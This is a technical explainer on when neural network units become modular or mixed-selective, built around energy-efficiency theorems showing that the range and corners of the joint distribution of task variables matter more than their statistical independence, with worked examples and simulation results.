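# Statistical independence of task variables and the choice between modular and mixed-selective units

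## What modular and mixed-selective units are

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, carries information in the activity of many simple units. A modular unit tracks one variable. For example, neurons in the visual cortex encode the orientation of an edge, and grid cells in the entorhinal cortex encode an animal's location. A mixed-selective unit responds to two or more variables. Both kinds occur in brains and in trained artificial networks, and researchers in neuroscience and machine learning want to know what determines which kind appears.

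### Sources and units

A source is one of the underlying variables that generate the data or define the task. A unit is a single neuron, biological or artificial, with one activity value for each input. If a rat runs along a straight track with a reward of sugar water somewhere on it, the task has two sources, the rat's position and the reward's location. A unit is modular if its activity depends on only one of these, for example if it rises as the rat runs east, wherever the reward is. A unit whose activity changes with both is mixed-selective.

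*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), whose definition this section follows, calls a code modular if each unit is functionally dependent on at most one source. A unit can correlate with other sources without functionally depending on them. Suppose the reward is usually near the east end of an enclosure and the rat spends most of its time there. A unit that depends only on the reward's location will tend to be active when the rat is in the east, so its recorded activity will correlate with the rat's position. But if the experimenter moves the rat and leaves the reward alone, the unit's activity stays the same, so the unit is still modular.

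Some neuroscientists define mixed selectivity more narrowly. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, apply the term only to neurons that respond to several statistically independent variables. This definition suits an experiment in which every cue appears equally often in every context, but it would exclude many of the cases of interest here, where the sources depend on each other.

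*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) stresses that several units may carry the same source and all still be modular. A source such as a place on a floor has two coordinates, so it needs more than one unit anyway. Whether a unit counts as modular also depends on which variables are listed as the sources. For example, a unit that tracks the distance and direction from a rat to a reward is mixed-selective if the sources are position and reward location, but modular if they are position and displacement from the reward.

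Mixing can be linear or nonlinear. It is linear if the effect of changing one source does not depend on the value of the other. The activity of a linear mixed-selective unit is a weighted sum of the sources, for example twice the position plus three times the reward location. Moving the rat half a metre east then adds 1 to the activity wherever the reward is. A unit that fires only when the rat has reached the reward is nonlinear, because moving the rat to the east end raises its activity only if the reward is there.

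Experiments have found both linear and nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* reports neurons that coded space and reward together, mostly as a linear combination with little sign of interaction. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports nonlinear mixing in a task that paired a sample cue with a later test cue. The mixed-selective cells were about six times as active for one pairing as for the others.

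Linear and nonlinear mixed selectivity affect the population code differently. Tye and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons, two possible stimuli and two possible contexts. Each of the four conditions is a point in a space whose axes are the three neurons' activities. If every neuron is purely selective, the four points form a rectangle. Replacing one neuron with a linear mixed-selective one tilts the rectangle but leaves it flat. Replacing it with a nonlinear one instead moves the points out of a single plane to form a tetrahedron, which adds a dimension to the code. Linear mixing therefore mainly changes the code's orientation, so it is harder to explain than nonlinear mixing because what a network gains from it is not obvious.

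Tye and colleagues judge that pure selectivity is the exception in the cortex and is found mostly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave.

### Correlated sources that still occur in every combination

The joint distribution of two sources gives the probability of every combination of their values. If the rat and the reward can each be at either the west or the east end of the track, there are four combinations. When each occurs a quarter of the time, the sources are statistically independent, meaning that knowing where the reward is doesn't help predict where the rat is. The joint probability is then the product of the separate probabilities, p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂).

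Now suppose the rat and the reward are at the same end 90% of the time, split evenly between west and east, and at opposite ends the remaining 10%. The sources are strongly correlated, with a correlation coefficient of 0.8. Learning that the reward is in the east raises the probability that the rat is there from 50% to 90%. The support of the distribution is the set of combinations that occur, however rarely. All four combinations still occur, so the support is the same as it was under independence. It would shrink from four combinations to two only if the rat and the reward were never at opposite ends.

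Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, make the same distinction with photographs of animals. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are correlated, but a cow on sand is still possible. They say that the support factorises when every combination of source values can occur. Independent sources always meet this condition, but correlated sources can meet it too, as they do in this example.

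Range independence is a weaker condition than statistical independence, and it matters most for what follows. Two sources are range independent if their extreme values occur in every combination. For example, suppose a graph shows the rat's position on the horizontal axis and the reward's location on the vertical axis, with one dot for each situation that occurs. These sources are range independent if there are dots in all four corners, even if the middle is empty.

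Correlation doesn't reliably show whether the corners are filled. In the 90% example, the correlation is high and every corner has a dot. Now suppose the track also has a middle spot, and four situations occur equally often: the rat is at the west or east end with the reward in the middle, or the reward is at the west or east end with the rat in the middle. The correlation is zero, but all four corners are empty because the rat and the reward are never both at an end.

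### Why a linear code can be rotated

An autoencoder is the simplest setting for studying whether units will be modular. It is a network that learns to reproduce its input from the activities of a layer of units, so those activities must retain the information needed for the reproduction. Dorrell and colleagues analyse a linear version, in which the activities are z = As + b and the reproduction is s = Cz + d. Here s lists the values of the sources, z lists the activities of the units, A and C are matrices of connection weights, and b and d are constants.

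Such a network can carry the same information in endlessly many ways. Measure the rat's position p and the reward's location r from the middle of the track, and give each its own unit. Now replace those two units with

u = (p + r)/√2 and v = (p − r)/√2.

Both new units are mixed-selective, and the original variables can be recovered exactly, since p = (u + v)/√2 and r = (u − v)/√2. The code has been rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work as well, provided the readout weights undo the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, state this for a network with two linear layers, which computes the same function if the first layer's output is rotated and the second layer undoes the rotation. A single unit could then represent any feature, so asking what it encodes would be pointless.

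Individual units are therefore meaningful only if something singles out their axes, and a penalty on activity energy is not enough to do that. Activity energy is the sum of the units' squared activities, averaged over all inputs. A unit with activity 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has an energy of 2, while a unit with a steady activity of 1 has an energy of 1, although their mean activity is the same. Rotation does not change the energy, since u² + v² = p² + r². It does not change the sum of the squared weights either, so weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small, also cannot pick out an angle. Without weight decay, though, these networks could halve every activity and double every read-out weight, which would cut their energy to a quarter without changing their output.

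Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and many artificial networks have a similar restriction from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the example above, v is negative whenever the reward lies east of the rat. To carry v in full, a nonnegative unit needs a constant added to its activity. The size of that constant depends on the angle of the code, so different angles no longer use the same amount of energy.

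In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis, or set of axes, privileged when something in the architecture makes those directions special, such as an activation function applied to each unit separately. Language models' word vectors have no privileged basis, and researchers look for meaningful directions in them instead. Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not ensure that they will.

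Brown and colleagues tested whether the axes matter in a nonlinear network. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the signals entering a layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. Retraining could not undo the rotation. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, and it rose more when the rotation was in a later layer. The axes of a nonlinear network are therefore not interchangeable. But two networks that started from different random weights did not learn the same set of units, so many choices of axes can work. The experiment does not show whether the units in any of them are modular.

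### What depends on the answer

Recording one neuron at a time works well for explaining what a brain region does if its neurons are modular. If they are mixed-selective, a neuron's response to one variable is only part of its role, so neuroscientists have to record many neurons and vary several variables together.

Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial networks compute their answers, face the same problem. In an ideal image classifier, Elhage and colleagues write, each neuron would fire for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and a person could understand the network by examining one neuron at a time. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but such neurons appear to be rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to unrelated features, and researchers call them polysemantic.

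The question also matters in practice when someone wants to remove a capability from a trained model, such as a dangerous skill learned along with harmless ones. Switching off the skill's units removes it and spares the other skills if none of them use those units, but damages any that do. The loss of performance on knowledge that should stay is called the retain cost. Knowing in advance, from the data alone, which capabilities will share units would help predict that loss and perhaps reduce it.

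### Four accounts of mixing

The energy account starts from the two constraints above, nonnegative activity and a penalty on energy use. Whittington and colleagues proved that these constraints favour modular units in a linear code when the sources are independent. Dorrell and colleagues extended the result to any dataset and found that modularity depends on the data's support near its corners and on the correlations between sources. Separate units encode range-independent sources. If enough of a corner is missing, mixing sources saves energy, so mixed-selective units can arise even when the task doesn't require them.

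On the computation account, mixing is useful because nonlinear mixed-selective units add dimensions to the code, which lets a simple downstream neuron pick out combinations of sources that it could not otherwise separate. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) find that modules emerge in artificial networks to support complex behaviour, such as context-dependent behaviour, only when the input is low-dimensional. They also find that modular networks learn related tasks quickly, whereas non-modular networks learn unrelated tasks quickly.

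The third account is that a network may have more features to represent than it has units, so some features must share units. Elhage and colleagues call the result superposition. The features lie in overlapping directions and interfere with one another to some extent. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

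Each of these three explanations can be true of different networks or different parts of one brain. Dorrell and colleagues accept that computation probably explains much of the mixing in areas such as the cerebellum, but propose that saving energy can also cause mixing, even without a nonlinear task.

On the subspace account, the rotation problem is an objection to the whole debate over modular and mixed-selective units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two functions can occupy separate directions of population activity even when every unit takes part in both. The modules are then "rotated off the coordinate axes", and a count of mixed-selective units will miss them. Their causal test is to delete one set of directions and see whether one function fails while the other survives, then do the reverse. If a network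 passes, it may be possible to remove a capability cleanly even though no single unit is dedicated to it.

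## The energy argument for independent sources

Whittington and colleagues presented the first version of the energy account in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It consists of two theorems about linear codes and a set of simulations, some with nonlinear networks. They call sources "task factors" and describe a code made up of modular units as "disentangled". Both theorems describe the code that uses the least energy, and the simulations test whether training finds that code.

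### Theorem 1, step by step

Suppose a task has several statistically independent sources, e₁, e₂ and so on. Each has mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The activities of the units are a linear function of the sources,

z = Me + b,

where M_jk is the weight of source k in unit j, and b_j is a constant, or bias, that sets the unit's baseline. A unit is modular if at most one of its weights is nonzero. Whittington and colleagues impose two constraints. No activity may be negative, and the variances of all the units must add up to a fixed amount C. Without the second constraint, the cheapest code would be silence.

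A unit's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The sources average to zero, so the mean activity of unit j is b_j. The total energy is therefore C plus the sum of the squared biases. Since C is fixed, one code has lower energy than another only if it has a smaller sum of squared biases.

The bias has to lift the unit's lowest activity to zero. The weighted sum of the sources is lowest when every source sits at its least favourable extreme, which is −a if its weight is positive and a if its weight is negative. Because the sources are independent, that combination does occur, and the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima:

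min (Me)_j = −a Σ_k |M_jk|.

A larger bias than necessary wastes energy, so the best choice is b_j = a Σ_k |M_jk|. Squaring it produces the square of each weight and also the product of every pair of weights:

b_j² = a² Σ_k M_jk² + a² Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk||M_jl|.

The variances of independent sources add up, so unit j has variance σ² Σ_k M_jk². Summed over all units, the first term of b_j² is therefore (a²/σ²)C, and the total energy comes to

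(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk||M_jl|.

The first part is the same for every permitted code. The second part is a sum of nonnegative products, and it is zero only if no unit has two nonzero weights. Every minimum-energy code is therefore modular.

The derivation uses independence only to establish that the worst values of all the sources can occur together and that the sources are uncorrelated. Each of these conditions is weaker than independence.

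### Two sources and two units

If two independent sources are each uniform between −1 and 1, then a = 1 and σ² = 1/3. Whittington and colleagues illustrate their proof with a unit whose weights are 0.8 and −0.6. If a second unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8, the code is a rotation of the two sources by about 37 degrees.

The first unit's weighted sum reaches its minimum of −1.4 when e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1, so the unit needs a bias of 1.4. The second unit needs the same bias, because its sum falls to −1.4 when both sources are at −1. Each unit has a variance of (0.64 + 0.36)/3 = 1/3, so its energy is 1/3 + 1.4², or about 2.29. Together they use about 4.59.

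If each source instead has its own unit with a weight of 1, the variance of each unit is still 1/3, but the bias falls to 1. Each unit then uses 1.33 in energy, and the pair uses 2.67. The mixed code needs 72% more energy to carry the same information.

If the activities of the two units are plotted against each other, the possible states of this code fill a square. Nonnegativity confines the square to the upper right quadrant, and energy is the average squared distance from the origin. A square with sides parallel to the axes can have a corner at the origin. A tilted square of the same size touches the axes only at its corners, so its centre lies farther from the origin and the code uses more energy.

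For a tilt of θ, the total energy is 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|. It peaks at 4.67 for a tilt of 45 degrees, but it rises fastest at the start, and the first 5 degrees add 13%. Without nonnegativity, neither unit would need a bias, and the energy would be 0.67 at every angle.

However, the fixed total variance in Theorem 1 ensures only that the code carries some information, not that it carries information about both sources. For example, a single unit with a weight of √2 on the first source and a bias of √2 has the required variance and also uses an energy of 2.67, but it carries no information about the second source.

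### Theorem 2: reproducing mixed data

Theorem 2 closes this gap by requiring the network to reproduce its data, which are mixtures of the sources, x = De. Each column of D describes how one source affects the data. If x holds the readings of 50 sensors, for example, the first column lists how strongly the first source affects each sensor. The read-out must recover the data exactly, x = Wz + c, where W holds the read-out weights and c is a constant.

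In its corrected form the theorem has four conditions:

- The activities are nonnegative.
- They are a linear function of the sources.
- The squared read-out weights add up to a fixed number R.
- The columns of D are orthonormal up to a common scale, meaning that they are at right angles to each other and equally long.

Under these conditions, every minimum-energy code is modular, and every source has at least one unit. Whittington and colleagues added the second condition in October 2026 because a nonlinear mixed code can use less energy than the best linear one. They also tightened the third condition, which originally required only that R be finite. Under that weaker condition, no code has the least energy, because the activities can keep shrinking while the read-out weights grow.

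The proof adds one step to that of Theorem 1. The energy is now

(σ² + a²) Σ M_jk² + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk||M_jl|,

and the total variance is no longer fixed in advance. Instead, exact reproduction requires WM = D, so small weights in M force large weights in W. With n sources and columns of length d, the sum of the squared weights in M cannot fall below n²d²/R. Reaching that floor requires the columns of M to be at right angles and equally long, and W to have no superfluous weights. Plenty of mixed codes meet these requirements, including the 37-degree code above. Only modular codes, though, also make the cross terms vanish. A modular code can do both at once, which makes its energy, (σ² + a²)n²d²/R, the minimum.

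With two uniform sources, d = 1 and R = 2, the formula gives 2.67 again. Both codes in the two-unit example have R = 2, so the comparison between them was fair. Doubling R to 4 would halve the minimum energy.

The theorem shows that nonnegativity and low energy are enough to make the network's units align with individual sources, even though the network only has to predict mixtures of them and is never given the sources separately.

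Orthonormal mixing is a demanding condition, but Whittington and colleagues show that a random D comes close to meeting it when there are many observations and few sources. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) analyses any other linear mixing. If two sources leave similar patterns in the data, the penalty on weights favours similar encodings for them, because the read-out then mostly has to reproduce their sum. This can lead units to mix sources that they would otherwise separate. It can also lead them to separate sources that the data alone would have favoured mixing with the opposite sign.

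Whittington and colleagues conjectured that a weak enough weight penalty would keep units modular under any mixing, but the newer condition rules this out. For the two uniform sources, with columns of equal length, it implies mixed units whenever the columns are less than about 41 degrees apart, however weak the penalty. So statistical independence alone does not guarantee modular units, because the outcome also depends on how the sources are mixed in the data.

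### What each constraint contributes

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes the constraints as breaking symmetries. Without them, a code could be freely rescaled or rotated. The energy constraint fixes the scale, and the nonnegativity constraint fixes the rotation.

The penalty on activity matters because it penalizes the bias. Without it, a mixed unit could have a bias large enough to keep its activity nonnegative at any angle, so the nonnegativity constraint would not rule out any angle.

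The penalty on weights stops the activities from shrinking towards zero. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for encodings of a given size, it also keeps the encodings of different sources at right angles. Suppose the first source raises only unit 1, by 1, while the second raises unit 1 by 0.6 and unit 2 by 0.8. To recover the first source, the read-out needs extra weight to subtract what the second one added to unit 1. The squared read-out weights add up to 3.125, compared with 2 for encodings at right angles. Rotating the code leaves the weight penalty unchanged, so the choice between the modular code and the one rotated by 37 degrees depends on nonnegativity and the penalty on activity.

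Sparsity cannot take the place of nonnegativity in separating uniform sources, even though ReLUs also produce many zeros. A sparsity penalty penalizes the sum of the absolute activities instead of the sum of their squares, which favours codes in which most units are near zero. This breaks rotational symmetry, but for uniform sources it selects the wrong angle. Without nonnegativity, two pure units have an average total absolute activity of 1, while two units rotated by 45 degrees have 0.94, so the penalty favours the rotated units. Two uniform sources fill a square, which fits best into the diamond-shaped contours of the penalty when it stands on a corner, and this orientation gives the most mixed code.

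### Simulations with six sources

Whittington and colleagues tested the theory on networks that learn from labelled examples. They drew six independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1, and multiplied them by a random orthogonal matrix to make the inputs. The targets were six random linear combinations of the same variables. They trained a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 units to predict the targets from the inputs. The training loss was the prediction error plus penalties on negative activities, squared activities and squared weights.

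They scored each active unit by how much of its information concerned the variable it was most informative about. The score is 0 if a unit is equally informative about all six variables and 1 if it is informative about only one.

With all three penalties, the hidden layer split into six separate groups of units, one for each variable. The units were mixed without the penalties, and also when Whittington and colleagues removed any single one. This is a good test of the argument, which needs all three. The result also extends slightly beyond Theorem 2, because the units separated even though the targets came from a six-by-six random matrix, whose columns usually overlap quite a lot.

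Results from the same set-up supported the argument about sparsity. Whittington and colleagues tried sparsity penalties of several strengths on the activities, and none produced modular units. A sparsity penalty on the weights also failed to produce them.

Next they trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers. On the linear data, every layer separated the six variables. They then cubed each input and left the targets unchanged, so the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion. With the cubed inputs, the early layers contained mixed-selective units and only the later layers separated the variables.

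That pattern makes sense because each input is the cube of a mixture of all six variables, so a unit that undoes the cubing of one input still carries a mixture. The targets, by contrast, are a linear read-out of the last hidden layer, much as in Theorem 2. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that their constraints push every layer to be as linearly related to the sources, and as modular, as its computation allows. This conjecture goes beyond what they proved, and the evidence for it comes from simulations. They report similar separation in networks trained without labels, including on images, and in a model of the brain's spatial cells.

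Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found much the same with a different penalty in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained a network to compute a separate nonlinear function of each of four independent inputs. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and began with all its inputs mixed. With no noise, or with noise of constant size, it solved the task without forming modules. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, the connections separated into four channels.

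Their analysis explains the difference. On average, noise of constant size acts like a penalty on squared weights, which does not change under rotation. Noise that grows with activity acts like a penalty on the product of a unit's activity and its outgoing weights, so highly active units with strong outgoing connections are penalized more. A linear network without biases formed no modules even with this kind of noise. Qian and colleagues used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values to a tenth instead of removing them, so strictly nonnegative activity does not seem essential.

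They also found that stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, and that the number of training examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. A network that sees too little data may therefore not develop modular units, even if they would use the least energy.

### Several units for one source, and categories

The theory does not determine how many units a source gets. Four copies of a modular unit, each with half the activity and half the read-out weight, give the read-out the same total as the original unit, since 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. Each copy uses a quarter of the original energy, so the total energy is also unchanged, and the same holds for the squared weights. Whittington and colleagues suggest that training may still favour fewer units, because it then has fewer weights to align.

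Dorrell and colleagues extended the argument to sources that need several units, such as an angle on a circle. If two such sources are independent, the code that uses the least energy keeps them in separate groups of units, although each group may mix the coordinates of its own source. They also showed that modular units use the least energy for independent sources when energy use grows as any power of activity above 1, not only as the square. When energy use is the plain sum of activities, they could prove only that splitting a mixed unit into modular ones does not increase it.

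Categories need separate treatment because they are not independent. An object that is a cat isn't also a dog, so if each category is a variable that is 1 when present and 0 otherwise, no two of them are ever 1 together. Whittington and colleagues prove a theorem for this case, assuming equally likely categories, nonnegative activities, and a linear read-out that has no constant term and whose weights have a fixed total size. Under these assumptions, each unit in the code that uses the least energy responds to at most one category.

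The reason differs from the one in Theorem 1 because biases play no part. The read-out is easiest when the activity patterns for different categories are at right angles. Two nonnegative patterns can be at right angles only if no unit is active in both. Suppose two units respond to cats with activities of 0.8 and 0.6, and to dogs with 0.6 and 0.8. This code uses as much energy as one with a cat unit and a dog unit, but its patterns are so similar that the squared read-out weights needed to tell them apart add up to about 25.5 instead of 2.

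Sparsity did help when Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories. The units separated the categories under either the usual constraints or a sparsity penalty. They offer the theorem as a possible explanation for "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to one particular person or concept. A brain would need such cells only for concepts that another part of the brain reads out.

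## Why the range of the joint distribution matters more than independence

Whittington and colleagues assumed that sources are independent, but their proof needs only a weaker condition. Many dependent sources also reach their extremes together, and the energy calculation can include a term for correlation. Dorrell and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption and worked out exactly which datasets favour modular units.

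The model is the linear autoencoder described earlier, with more units than sources. It must reproduce every example in a finite dataset exactly, using nonnegative activities. It minimizes the activity energy plus λ times the sum of all squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the weight penalty.

### When a mixed unit saves energy

Suppose two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, each have mean 0 and range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries only one source needs a bias of 1 to offset its minimum of −1. A single mixed unit could carry s₁ + s₂ instead. As in Theorem 1, the total variance is the same either way, so only the squared biases differ. They sum to 1² + 1² = 2 for the two modular units and equal b² for the mixed unit, where b is just large enough to offset the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ in the data.

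If both sources equal −1 in any example, then b is 2 and b² is 4, which favours separate units. If the sum never falls below −1, then b is 1, which favours the mixed unit. The two options are equal at b = √2, or about 1.41, so mixing is better only if the lowest sum is above about −1.41. A dataset whose lowest sum is −1.8 still favours separate units, even though its sources never reach their minima together.

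The other corners matter in the same way, because a unit's activity can fall as a source rises. For example, a unit that carries s₁ − s₂ needs a large bias if s₁ is ever −1 while s₂ is 1.

### The inequality

The general theorem covers any number of sources, with any correlations. Write s̄ⱼ for source j minus its mean, and let a mixed unit have weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The cheapest code is modular if and only if

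(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

for every w that combines two or more sources. Here w·s̄ is the weighted sum of the sources, each minimum is the lowest value in the dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average over the dataset.

The first term on the left is the squared bias of the mixed unit. The second is the variance that the unit gains from correlation between its sources, or loses if the term is negative. The terms on the right are the squared biases of the modular units that could replace it. The left side minus the right side is exactly the extra energy that the mixed unit uses. If at least one choice of w makes this difference negative, the best code contains a mixed unit.

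The formula assumes a sign convention. A modular unit's activity can either increase or decrease as its source increases, and the more efficient option is the one that needs the smaller bias. If a source's lowest value is further from the mean than its highest value is, the source's sign has to be flipped before applying the formula.

The first half of the proof shows that if the inequality always holds, no code with a mixed unit can have the lowest total energy. Replacing the mixed unit with one unit per source, with weights of the same size, lowers the activity energy. It does not raise the weight energy, because modular encodings are at right angles to each other.

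If some w violates the inequality, a modular code can be improved by moving a little of each source's encoding into a new unit that mixes the sources in the proportions given by w. If the new unit's weights have size ε, activity energy falls by an amount proportional to ε². The encodings of the sources now overlap slightly, also in proportion to ε², but the read-out weights grow only with the square of that overlap, or ε⁴. For a small enough ε, the drop in activity energy outweighs the growth in the read-out weights, whatever the value of λ. The theorem therefore does not include λ, which affects how much the best code mixes the sources but not whether it mixes them.

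### The ellipse test

There are infinitely many choices of w to check, but Dorrell and colleagues also prove an equivalent test that works on a graph of the data. It uses a matrix F, which for two sources is

F = [ m₁²  −c ; −c  m₂² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows, mⱼ is the distance from the mean of source j to its lowest value, and c is the covariance of the sources. With more sources, F has the squared distances on its diagonal and the negative covariances everywhere else. The inequality then becomes (min w·s̄)² > wᵀFw.

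The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The convex hull of the data is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the data points. The units are modular if and only if the hull encloses the ellipse.

The two tests agree because one convex shape contains another exactly when it extends at least as far in every direction. In the direction w, the ellipse extends to √(wᵀFw) and the hull extends to the largest value of w·s̄ in the data. Comparing these distances gives the earlier inequality with a maximum in place of the minimum. The two forms are equivalent because the test covers both w and −w.

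For uncorrelated sources between −1 and 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the full square. Suppose the data fill the square evenly and then lose four equal corners. The sources stay uncorrelated, so the circle doesn't change. The units stay modular until the cuts touch the circle, leaving a regular octagon with 17% less area than the square. Cutting any further makes mixed-selective units more efficient than modular ones.

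At the octagon, the hull touches the circle on the diagonals, and mixing neither increases nor decreases energy use. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues settle such borderline cases by requiring the hull to enclose the ellipse and touch it only along the source axes.

The graphical test can fail for sparse sources. If the covariance is larger than m₁m₂, the points form a curve that extends to infinity instead of an ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues say that the units must then mix, but this contradicts their own inequality. Suppose two features, coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, each appear in 10% of examples and appear together in 5%. Each m is 0.1, so m₁m₂ is 0.01, while the covariance is 0.04. A unit that adds the two features uses an energy of 0.3, whereas two separate units use 0.2 in total. Every other mixture also uses more energy than the units it would replace,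 so the best code is modular. The inequality is therefore safer than the graphical test for sparse features.

### A three-by-three grid

Suppose each of two sources can be −1, 0 or 1, so the possible combinations form a grid of nine points. The table applies the inequality to several datasets. The points in each dataset are equally likely, except in the last row, where the two sources are equal in 90% of examples.

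| Points in the dataset | Covariance | w tested | Left side | Right side | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0 | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | Modular |
| Centre removed | 0 | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | Modular |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) removed | −2/7 | (1, 1) | 3/7 | 2 | Mixed |
| Only (−1, −1) removed | −9/64 | (1, 1) | 1.28 | 1.53 | Mixed |
| Only the four side midpoints | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | Mixed |
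| Only the four corners, correlated | 0.8 | (1, −1) | 2.4 | 2 | Modular |

Removing the centre makes the sources statistically dependent, because s₂ can no longer be 0 when s₁ is 0, but the units stay modular because the hull and F don't change. The dataset of four side midpoints is the earlier example in which the rat and the reward are never both at an end of the track. Its sources are uncorrelated, but the best code is mixed because the hull is a diamond and part of the circle lies outside it.

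When (−1, −1) and (1, 1) are missing, the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ is −1. The left side is therefore 1 − 4/7 = 3/7, far below 2. A unit with activity s₁ + s₂ + 1 has an average energy of 11/7, half the total for the two modular units it would replace.

For this dataset, keeping two mostly modular units and adding a third for the sum is better than rotating the code by 45 degrees. A rotated code also needs a unit for s₁ − s₂, and the dataset still contains the corners that make that unit use a lot of energy. The rotated pair would use 3.64 in energy, compared with 3.14 for the modular pair. If a tenth of each source's squared encoding weight moves to the third unit, the activity energy falls by 5%, while the squared read-out weights rise by only 1%.

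Removing one corner point from this coarse grid causes mixing, but removing a single point from a finer grid cuts off much less of the square. By the same inequality, a nine-by-nine grid could lose the six points nearest one corner and still favour modular units.

The last row is the earlier example in which the rat and the reward are at the same end of the track 90% of the time. For the difference s₁ − s₂, the left side exceeds the right by 2(1 − c), where c is the covariance, which here equals the correlation. It reaches 1 only when the rat and the reward are always at the same end. Modular units are therefore optimal at any correlation below 1.

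However, the advantage of modular units shrinks as the sources agree more often. If the sources are independent, a unit for the difference has a 50% higher loss than the two modular units. The gap falls to 10% if they agree 90% of the time, and to 1% if they agree 99% of the time. The theorem identifies the optimal code in all three cases, but in the last one, finding it during training reduces the loss very little.

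### Why filled corners are enough

Dorrell and colleagues derive from the theorem that if the data include every corner, a property called range independence, the best code is modular, however unequal the probabilities. *Don't Cut Corners*, an earlier version by Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), stated this rule only for sources whose range is symmetric about their mean. The published version removes that restriction.

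When every corner occurs, the bias of a mixed unit must equal the sum of the biases of the modular units it would replace. Its activity is therefore x + y, where x and y are the nonnegative activities of those modular units. The average of (x + y)² is the average of x² + y² plus twice the average of xy. The xy term is positive because x and y are both above zero in at least one corner, and splitting the mixed unit into two modular units removes it.

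Units can be modular even when some corners are missing, as the octagon shows, but anyone who relies on the rule should check the corners for all the sources jointly. Dorrell and colleagues formally state the rule as a condition on pairs of sources, which is too weak when there are three or more. Suppose that three sources each take the values −1 and 1, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two are equal. Any two of them are independent and fill all four of their corners. However, only four of the eight combinations of all three occur, and their sum never falls below −1. A unit with activity s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 1 uses an energy of 4, while the three modular units use 6 in total, so the best code is mixed even though every pair of sources meets the condition.

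The rule also holds outside this autoencoder. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues study a broader class of problems with nonnegative activities and an energy penalty, where the best solution is unique up to rotations and biases. They show that no optimal code in this class mixes two range-independent sets of variables.

Roth and colleagues reached a similar view from machine learning. Many methods for separating the factors behind a set of images push the learned variables towards statistical independence, which is the wrong target if the real factors are correlated. They instead encouraged the values of each pair of learned variables to occur in all combinations, regardless of how often each combination occurred. Adding this criterion to existing methods improved separation by more than 60% on common benchmarks with correlated factors. The criterion concerns the whole support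 of the joint distribution, whereas the energy argument depends mostly on its corners.

### Cutting corners in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the theorem in the linear setting, where they had proved it. They built two datasets that differed by a single point. In the dataset with the point, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every unit's weights lined up with one source. Removing the point left part of the ellipse outside the hull, and mixed units appeared.

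They then generated many datasets, found the best code for each, and measured the angle between the most mixed unit's weights and the nearest source axis. The inequality correctly predicted which datasets would give an angle of zero. The size of the violation also predicted how mixed the other codes were fairly well, although the theorem does not cover this. Multiinformation, a standard measure of how far a set of variables is from statistical independence, did not predict which codes were modular.

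For nonlinear networks, the theorem is only a rough guide. It suggests that removing the corners of the joint distribution should cause mixing, while removing central points or adding correlations that leave the corners intact should cause much less. To compare these changes fairly, Dorrell and colleagues matched them by multiinformation, so that they made the sources equally dependent. They measured modularity with a score that discounts information a unit carries about one source only because it encodes another.

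The first nonlinear task was to locate a single lit pixel in a nine-by-nine image. The image was divided into nine regions of nine pixels each, and the network had to report both the region ("where") and the position within it ("what"). The network had 25 hidden ReLU units and penalties on activities and weights. When all 81 combinations of region and position were equally common, the hidden units split into one group for "what" and another for "where". Without the constraints, they mixed the two.

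Dorrell and colleagues then changed the training data in three ways:

- They removed combinations from one corner of the what-where grid. Losing one combination did not break modularity, but losing more produced mixed units.
- They removed combinations along the diagonals, starting at the centre. Even when they had removed both diagonals completely, including the four corner points, the units did not become mixed.
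- They duplicated combinations along a diagonal, which correlated "what" with "where" but left every combination in place. This caused less mixing than a corner cut that made the sources equally dependent.

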